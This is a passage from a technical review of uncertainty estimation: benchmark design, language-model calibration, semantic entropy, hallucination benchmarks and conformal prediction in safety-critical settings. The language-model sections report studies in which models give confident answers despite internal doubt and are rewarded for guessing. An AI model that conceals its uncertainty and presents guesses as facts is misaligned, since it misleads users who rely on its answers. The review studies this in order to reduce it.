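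When the correct epistemic uncertainty is known, researchers can test the effect of a single design feature, such as spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation raised the correlation between estimated and correct epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 or 0.11 for four methods that compute uncertainty from one network's features. It made no difference for ensembles and dropout, which rely on disagreement between models. These results cover only regression on tabular data, and methods did better when the random functions were similar to the kind they assume.

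### Rankings that change with the training set

Even when researchers agree on a test, one result may not be enough to tell which method is better. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods on five regression datasets with 30 to 500 training examples. They trained each method on 50 random training sets of each size and calculated the probability that one method has a better average score than another.

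The table gives this probability for Monte Carlo dropout against a deep ensemble, using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

| Dataset | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 30 | 0.014 |
| Artificial data | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 200 | 0.019 |
| Strength of concrete | 200 | 0.450 |

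The ranking reversed between 30 and 50 examples on the artificial data, and it reversed in the opposite direction between 50 and 200 examples on the energy data. On the concrete data, there was still no clear winner at 500 examples.

A difference in averages can also be too small to show up reliably in a single experiment. On the artificial data with 50 examples, dropout had an average CRPS of 0.192 and the ensemble 0.206, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.017 across training sets. By Zhan and colleagues' formula, the gap would have to be about 0.019 for a new experiment to put the two methods in the same order 80 per cent of the time. The actual gap was 0.014, so a researcher who trained each method once would get the order wrong about one time in four, if the two scores vary independently.

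Rankings are more stable on benchmarks with large training sets. On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues found correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 among rankings from different runs, depending on the task.

### Scores and decisions

A reliable score can still rank models wrongly for a particular use. Suppose that missing a disease is nine times as harmful as treating a healthy patient. A doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 0.1. A model that gives every sick patient 0.3 and every healthy patient 0.05 leads to perfect decisions. Its accuracy looks poor, because accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5 and counts every sick patient as missed.

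Schneider and colleagues use the fact that, for decisions between two actions, a proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses at all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log loss weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as 0.5. Accuracy puts all the weight on 0.5. No weights can reproduce ECE's rankings, because each prediction's effect on ECE depends on the other predictions in its bin.

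Schneider and colleagues call all three weightings pathological, which is too harsh for the Brier score. Its equal weights are reasonable when a researcher does not know how people will use the model. They recommend choosing weights that reflect the likely costs. In their experiments, scores weighted this way consistently matched how useful the models were for making decisions, while the conventional scores did not. A hospital that knows its own costs can directly calculate the average cost of each model's decisions.

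### The case for and against OOD benchmarks

Paplhám and colleagues' results are a strong reason not to use OOD detection as a general test of epistemic uncertainty. The best score for the task does not depend on what the network has learned, and the ranking of methods can change with the unfamiliar inputs a researcher picks.

Wizgall and colleagues demonstrated this by training 17 methods on the chemical measurements of white wines and using epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. Red wines are mostly far from white ones in these measurements, and the ranking of methods by how well they detected red wines closely matched the ranking by how correct their uncertainty was. The index of agreement was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means no association. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the index fell to between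 0.49 and 0.64, and ensembles overtook the methods based on Gaussian processes.

A detector can also succeed for irrelevant reasons. In the age-estimation test, the unfamiliar pictures included drawings, dolls and animals. A simple classifier separated these from the ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 0.98. But it also separated the same photographs from another source's ordinary photographs of faces, with an AUROC of 0.94, although a network could estimate age from those too. The classifier was therefore partly detecting the style of the source.

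The benchmarks are still worth keeping, especially for developers who want to detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues accept that the benchmarks are directly relevant to that purpose. The benchmarks also need no labels for the unfamiliar inputs, whereas CIFAR-10H needed about half a million labels. On CIFAR-10, the methods ranked almost identically on near and far detection, with a correlation of 0.92.

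Another reason is that the regret test on CIFAR-10H uses only test pictures from the same source as the training data. It measures whether a network is more uncertain where its predictions are worse on such pictures, so a network could pass and still be certain about every picture from elsewhere. Regret is not even well defined for a picture of a bird given to a classifier of cats and dogs, because no distribution over the two classes is correct. Judging uncertainty far from the training data therefore still requires tests with unfamiliar inputs, but researchers should report the results as detection performance.

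### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should start from the intended use, since that determines the test.

| Intended use | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Sending doubtful cases to a person | Risk–coverage curve on data from the place of use |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | AUROC and false alarms on several near and far collections |
| Choosing examples to label | Accuracy after retraining, compared with random choice |
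| Finding errors that a better model could avoid | Regret, from repeated labels or a known truth |
| Weighing costs | Average cost of the decisions, or a proper score with suitable weights |

Every comparison should include an ordinary network's confidence, with and without temperature scaling. Researchers should also report each method's accuracy and its raw and rescaled areas, so that readers can tell whether a method scores well because it makes fewer errors or because it ranks them better. For shifted data, they should report results for each strength of shift separately, as Ovadia and colleagues did, because an average can hide the strength at which a method fails.

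Researchers should not use the unfamiliar inputs from the final test to choose a method's settings. When training data are scarce, they should repeat the comparison on many random training sets and report how often the ranking changes. They should also state which uncertainty quantity they scored, because the same deep ensemble produces an entropy, an average entropy and a mutual information, and these can rank differently. In Paplhám and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, when only the chosen class counted, the ensemble's epistemic estimate scored 0.35 at ordering regret, where 0 is perfect, and its total uncertainty scored 0.07.

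## Uncertainty in language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, a softmax turns the logits, one for each possible token, into a predictive distribution, and the model draws the next token from it. If the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, confidence and calibration mean the same thing as they do for an image classifier.

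*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that three language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were poorly calibrated on question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that a model with 52 billion weights was well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. The model could compare the given answers, but it chose "none of the above" too rarely because it was poor at recognising that all of them were wrong.

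### The probability of a sentence

The probability of a longer answer s to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(s | x) = Πᵢ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59, a 20-token answer 0.12, and a 100-token answer 0.00003. The exact wording of the longest answer is less likely, but the answer is no less likely to be true.

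A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives 0.9 for all three answers. But the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a date, and the model gives that date a probability of 0.1 and every other token almost 1. The corrected probability of the sentence is 0.89, although the date is probably wrong.

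Entropy can also be high because a model spreads its probability over different wordings of the same answer. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy over these sentences is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three possibilities, even though all three give the same answer.

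### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed calculating the entropy over meanings instead of sentences. Their method has four steps:

1. Put the same question to the model several times, with a different random seed each time. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in most tests.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
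3. Put answers with the same meaning into one group.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group.

If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, the simpler version gives 0.80 nats. Ten answers with different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all make the same claim give zero, whether the claim is true or false.

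The method therefore targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. They tested it on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and school mathematics, with six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions to make them harder. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from correct ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

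| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over sentences | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal features | 0.687 |

The trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it needs no training examples. But the models tested are old, and confabulations may make up a different share of a newer model's errors.

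For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, then measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers by meaning requires judgement. For example, the method marked one model as uncertain because some of its answers gave only the year in which a television service started and others gave the full date. The research group's summary, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), estimates that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this by using a simple linear function to estimate semantic entropy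 from the model's internal features, without repeated sampling.

High semantic entropy does not always indicate ignorance, because some questions have many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked any integer in that range at random would be right 74 per cent of the time, although its answers would have an entropy of 4.6 nats. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They sample from one model, so the samples reflect that model's total predictive uncertainty, not disagreement between models, which tends to shrink as networks grow.

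Consistent errors are the more serious problem. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is both confident and systematic. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a training method meant to reduce consistent errors. The method rewards a model for answering correctly, and for giving consistent answers when it is right and inconsistent ones when it is wrong.

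### Asking the model

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability of the token for "true" as the model's confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this confidence was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Calibration improved when the prompt contained worked examples, and the model judged short answers better when it could compare them with several of its other attempts.

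They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before seeing any particular answer. For each trivia question, the model produced 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training set included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". Because the log loss is strictly proper, the best prediction for that question is 20/30, or 0.67.

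The table shows how well this worked on other tasks. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the Brier score. The Brier score here is half the one defined earlier, so a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
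| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model's uncertainty rose far too much on the unfamiliar story task. It predicted that it would fail at nearly every story, and its Brier score was much worse than that of a constant 0.5. On arithmetic, it ranked the questions very well, but its probabilities were badly off. The school mathematics problems were new to both this version and the one with broader training. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident about them, while the other was overconfident.

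The simplest approach is to have the model state its confidence as a number or in words. This takes only one response and does not require access to token probabilities. However, the stated confidence is generated text, so it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that stated confidence is often too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty.

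### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using the log loss. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer.

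Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were not well calibrated and were typically overconfident.

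Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the log loss. Suppose the largest group of answers with the same meaning holds 70 per cent of the probability on certain questions but is correct on only 60 per cent of them. Moving some probability away from that group would lower the loss, so pretraining should already have done this. But the model writes one token at a time, so it can make this correction only if it can anticipate how its answers will divide by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues proved parts of this argument and tested the rest. As the argument predicts, models that could easily learn to predict the distribution of their own answers were better calibrated.

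The argument also explains why base language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers usually stop training a language model before its log loss on new text starts to rise, whereas they often train classifiers past that point to improve accuracy.

The argument does not hold under two common practices. The first is reinforcement learning, which replaces the log loss with a reward that need not favour calibrated probabilities. In one family of Mistral models, calibration was still fairly good after supervised training on example responses, which uses the log loss, but became much worse after training on preferences between responses. The second is step-by-step reasoning, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident.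 Their most common answer was almost always right, but many single attempts were wrong.

The leading models of 2026 combine reasoning with reinforcement learning, so this theory does not predict whether they will be calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired a post-trained model's calibration on three multiple-choice tests, which suggests that training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

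Developers can instead make calibration a goal of post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not they are correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reverses this incentive by rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors. After this training, most remaining errors came with low stated confidence, and the rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold without a loss of accuracy.

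How well such training works depends on the confidence values the model gives beforehand. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model already produces. If a model writes "95%" after almost every answer, it rarely produces a "40%" for training to reward. The paper's method therefore first trains the model on examples with more suitable confidence values.

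*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning from its confidence afterwards. If the model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, its confidence beforehand should be 0.6. After one attempt, its confidence should be higher if the reasoning succeeded and lower if it failed. *CALIBER* trains the two estimates on different targets and reports better calibration on mathematics and question answering.

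### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining.

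They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of answering, compared with zero for abstaining.

| Chance of being correct | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
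|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence while many others reward guessing. They also stress that the instructions should state the target. A model with a 0.6 chance of being right should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and abstain if it is 9, so it can choose correctly only if the instructions specify which applies.

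The arithmetic shows what the usual scoring rewards, but not how much of a given model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks rather than from reward models that score confident responses higher.

### Confident errors in current models

Some newer tests do penalise wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions without access to search, and told them to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers.

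The table compares two models from the 2025 paper with the leader on Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracy and either the net score or the hallucination rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 2025 | 39% | about 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | about 31% | about 49% |
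| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in 2025, at 4.8. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, even though the newer version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. Wrong answers have become much rarer, mainly because the newer model can answer far more questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more often than it declines to answer.

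Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, so very high rates are avoidable. But a model does not need much knowledge to have a low rate, because it can decline most of the questions it cannot answer. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8 per cent.

Abstaining leaves users without an answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8 per cent of subjects. Llama abstained more often and hallucinated on 30 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini declined about half of the questions, which the paper describes as too many.

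### What counts as far from the training data

A language model's training data can include much of the public internet, and developers often do not disclose the contents, so an outsider cannot measure how far a question is from the data. Even a question with unfamiliar wording may ask for a fact that appears in the data thousands of times. Examining particular ways the data can fail to supply an answer is more useful than trying to measure distance from the data.

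**Rare facts.** *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced the argument that a calibrated base model will make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues later extended this argument. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never occurred there. If 20 per cent of birthday facts occur once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays.

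For a birthday that was not in its training data, a calibrated language model would spread its probability evenly over all 365 days. This gives an entropy of 5.9 nats, and any date the model produces is almost certainly wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Repeated sampling can reveal this uncertainty, but each answer looked certain on its own. Such errors are avoidable because a post-trained model can output "I don't know" instead of a date.

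According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), Anthropic found a circuit in one of its models that produces "I don't know" by default. Familiar names switch it off, sometimes even when the model lacks the fact being asked about. This failure resembles that of the image classifier that gives an unfamiliar dog the features of a cat.

The prompt can also supply information missing from the training data. When Kadavath and colleagues added a relevant document to a trivia question, the model predicted a higher chance of answering correctly. How unfamiliar a question is therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

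**Events after the data cutoff.** *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. In one dataset, a question counted as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the model's training data ended. Models that were more accurate on the other questions in that dataset abstained less often on these. Semantic entropy may not detect such questions, because if the training text consistently names a former office-holder, all ten sampled answers may give that name, and the entropy will be zero.

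**False premises and missing information.** In the same tests, models recognised some well-known unanswerable questions almost perfectly but often accepted false premises or filled in missing details. In one example, the question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the dog's weight is not given. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. In two models, extra training in reasoning lowered the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions by an average of 24 per cent.

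Some of those reasoning models expressed doubt while working through a problem but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information. In both cases, the models did not convey their uncertainty to the user. These results come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and the low hallucination rates of some current models suggest that training can change this behaviour.

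Questions about common misconceptions can be close to the training data, because the false beliefs may appear there often. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on collections of such questions, because ordinary text contains a different mix of questions. But Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on one collection when the prompt listed the possible answers, so the question's format also matters.

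None of the six kinds of question in *AbstentionBench* covers languages that are rare in the training data, so its results may not hold for them. Semantic entropy has a further weakness in these languages because it also depends on how well the model that compares the answers handles the language. The entropy will be too high if that model puts paraphrases in separate groups, and too low if it groups answers with different meanings. A threshold chosen on English questions therefore needs to be tested again in each language.

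## Using uncertainty in safety-critical systems

A system that acts on a network's predictions usually compares an uncertainty score with a threshold. It acts on the prediction if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise it stops, switches to a simpler fallback or asks a person. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a car in the middle lane of a motorway can't, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down and pulling over. Asking a person only works if that person has time to look and can judge the case better than the network.

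### Alarms about rare events

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector catches 95 per cent of the OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the ordinary ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Fewer than 2 per cent of its 5,090 alarms are correct, and it misses five OOD inputs.

A camera recording 30 frames a second produces more than 100,000 inputs an hour, so these alarms could all come from a single hour of driving.

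The detector itself is very good, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width. But AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, so a benchmark result does not reveal the problem. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also means fewer OOD inputs are caught, as the table shows for the same detector.

| False alarm rate | OOD inputs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
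|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 10 | 77% |

The right threshold depends on how the harm of missing an OOD input compares with the work of checking alarms. At a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, a person checks about 54 alarms for each real one, so checking is worthwhile only if missing an OOD input would be worse than doing 54 checks. That may be true if the error could lead to a missed tumour, but not if it would only misfile a photograph.

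*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives figures for alarms in real use. In this study, named GEMINI, a program flagged mammograms that might show cancer, and senior readers reviewed the flagged cases again. The flags came from a cancer score rather than an uncertainty score, but either kind of flag creates extra cases to review. The program flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4 per cent. The readers recalled 55 of these women for further tests and found 11 cancers, one for every 122 flags.

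The burden was manageable because most reviews were short. About 90 per cent took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, and readers dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms. In a simulation, a stricter threshold would have flagged 896 cases and found 10 of the 11 cancers. A driver who has to take over a car at speed doesn't have a minute to assess the situation or earlier images to consult.

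### Conformal prediction

Instead of raising an alarm, a system can output a set of possible answers, which is small when the network is sure and large when it is not. Conformal prediction constructs such sets so that they contain the correct answer with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version. With 999 calibration cases and an error target of 10 per cent, it works as follows:

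1. Set aside 999 labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Give each case a score, which is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and an error target α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, compute one minus the probability of every class, and output all classes for which this is at most the threshold.

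If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. For the picture with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for chicken and 0.090 for dog, the output is "cat or chicken".

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. It assumes that the 999 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new case's score for its correct class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The prediction set contains the correct class exactly when that score is among the 900 smallest, which happens with probability 0.9.

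The guarantee holds however inaccurate the network is. If its scores were random noise, each set would contain a random 90 per cent or so of the classes. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer, is therefore a poor measure of how useful the sets are.

The method also works for regression. A developer can divide each calibration error by the network's predicted standard deviation σ and take the 900th smallest ratio. If it is 2.3, the interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus 2.3σ, instead of the 1.645σ for a perfect bell curve. This corrects the overall width of the intervals but not how the width varies from input to input. If σ does not grow away from the training data, as in the pendulum test with dropout, the conformal intervals will not grow there either.

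Developers can use the same counting argument to set an alarm threshold. If they set it at the 950th smallest of 999 uncertainty scores from ordinary inputs, a new ordinary input has a 5 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. This guarantees the false alarm rate but not how many OOD inputs the alarm will catch, because the calculation uses only ordinary inputs.

### What the guarantee averages over

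The 90 per cent coverage is an average over the calibration samples a developer might have drawn, but a developer has only one. With about 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the coverage of a particular system typically lies between 88 and 92 per cent. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with a large calibration set, about half of all samples give coverage below the target. With 999 cases, a more cautious threshold, at roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th, keeps coverage above 90 per cent for about 95 in 100 calibration samples.

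Like calibration, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so it can hold even when the sets fail for a subgroup. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, sets that always contain the correct answer for 90 per cent of people and never for the other 10 per cent still meet a 90 per cent target. If the developer knows the groups, running the procedure separately for each one gives the guarantee within each group, but every group then needs its own calibration cases.

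No method can extend this guarantee to every individual input using a finite calibration set without assumptions about the data's distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) cites proofs of this from 2012. When inputs are measured on a continuous scale, a new input will almost never match a calibration case exactly. The calibration data alone therefore can't determine its answer, and any useful prediction set depends on nearby inputs having similar answers.

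Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction on photographs of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis at the target rate overall, but more often than that for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

They also warn against treating a set with one class as a safe prediction. Consider a test for a disease with only two answers, healthy and diseased. A system could reach 90 per cent coverage in either of these ways:

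| Output | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One class, correct | 80% | 0% |
| Both classes | 10% | 90% |
| One class, wrong | 10% | 10% |

System B predicts a single class in one case out of ten and is wrong every time, yet its coverage is 90 per cent. In practice, sets with one class tend to be more accurate than others, but this comes from the network's confidence, not the conformal guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage targets included both kinds, so they did not help a doctor tell which kind a patient had. A hospital that wants guaranteed accuracy on the cases it handles automatically should use selective prediction, which has statistical procedures for providing that guarantee.

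### Reweighting after a shift

Exchangeability fails when the new inputs come from a different source than the calibration cases. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. They give each calibration case a weight w(x), which is how much more common its input is in the new setting than in the old one. Cases that resemble the new inputs therefore count more in setting the threshold.

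They tested the idea on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a target of 90 per cent.

| Setting | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift | 90.2% |
| Shift, ordinary method | 82.2% |
| Shift, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

The weights can be estimated by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor. The method needs examples of the new inputs but not their correct answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same strategy for changes in how common each class is, with weights that depend on the class instead of the input.

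After reweighting, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the calculation, so the calibration set behaves like a smaller one and coverage varies more from sample to sample. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05 per cent of the old data and about 1 per cent of the new. Each of its members gets a weight of about 21. A worst-case analysis would treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, but his sharper bound treats it as only about five times smaller, because so few of the new cases are in the subgroup.

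That bound applies to average coverage and offers the subgroup little protection. A calibration set of 1,000 cases has a 61 per cent chance of containing no one from the subgroup. The prediction sets could exclude the correct answer for every member of the subgroup and still reach an overall coverage target of 95 per cent.

The new input also has a weight, which affects how the method behaves where there are no data. The new input's score is unknown, so the method cautiously treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration cases with that score or lower hold at least 90 per cent of the total weight, including the new input's.

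| Weight of the new input | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900th smallest score |
| 11 | 909th smallest |
| 51 | 945th smallest |
| 111 | Largest score |
| Above 111 | Infinite, so the set contains every possible answer |

An input that is more than 111 times as common in the new setting as in the old one therefore gets a set containing every class, or an infinite interval. If the old source could never have produced the input, the ratio is not finite and the theorem no longer applies. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses the convention that the set is the whole space of answers when no calibration case carries any weight. Such a set is the conformal counterpart of giving every class equal probability. It avoids false confidence and keeps coverage at 100 per cent, but the user learns from it only that the system cannot help.

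Estimated weights can hide how far an input is from the calibration data. In about 2 per cent of cases, one type of classifier used by Tibshirani and colleagues assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which made the weight infinite. They limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical trouble. But an infinite weight is correct for an input unlike any calibration case, and the limit can produce a finite interval that no data support.

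Other corrections face the same trade-off. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), which also reweights the calibration cases, found that coverage on wildlife-camera pictures fell by roughly 10 per cent without correction. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) restored the target coverage for an ImageNet classifier on paintings, sketches and other renditions, but only with very large prediction sets.

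Stronger assumptions allow smaller sets. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), a paper on robot control, assumes that a model's errors change gradually from one situation to the next. The possible loss of coverage is then small close to the calibration data and grows with distance, but this guarantee depends on the assumption being true.

A small distribution shift may not show in average coverage. One test in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed 10 per cent corrupted images into ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Average coverage stayed at 90 per cent, but the standard method's coverage fell below that on the images where the classifier was least reliable.

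### Referral in medical imaging

Doctors screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, using photographs of the back of the eye. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 35,126 of these photographs and tested them on another 53,576. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, then simulated a clinic that sends the most uncertain cases to a doctor.

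The network was about 87 per cent accurate at detecting any retinopathy. When the simulated clinic referred the most uncertain fifth of photographs to a doctor, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90 per cent. In 100 photographs, the network made about 13 errors, of which about 5 were in the 20 referred photographs. The error rate was therefore about two and a half times as high in the referred photographs as in the rest, but the doctor would not see about 8 of the 13 errors.

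The table gives the AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. Messidor is a separate collection that the networks never trained on.

| Test photographs | Task | No referral | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Same source as training | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
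| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

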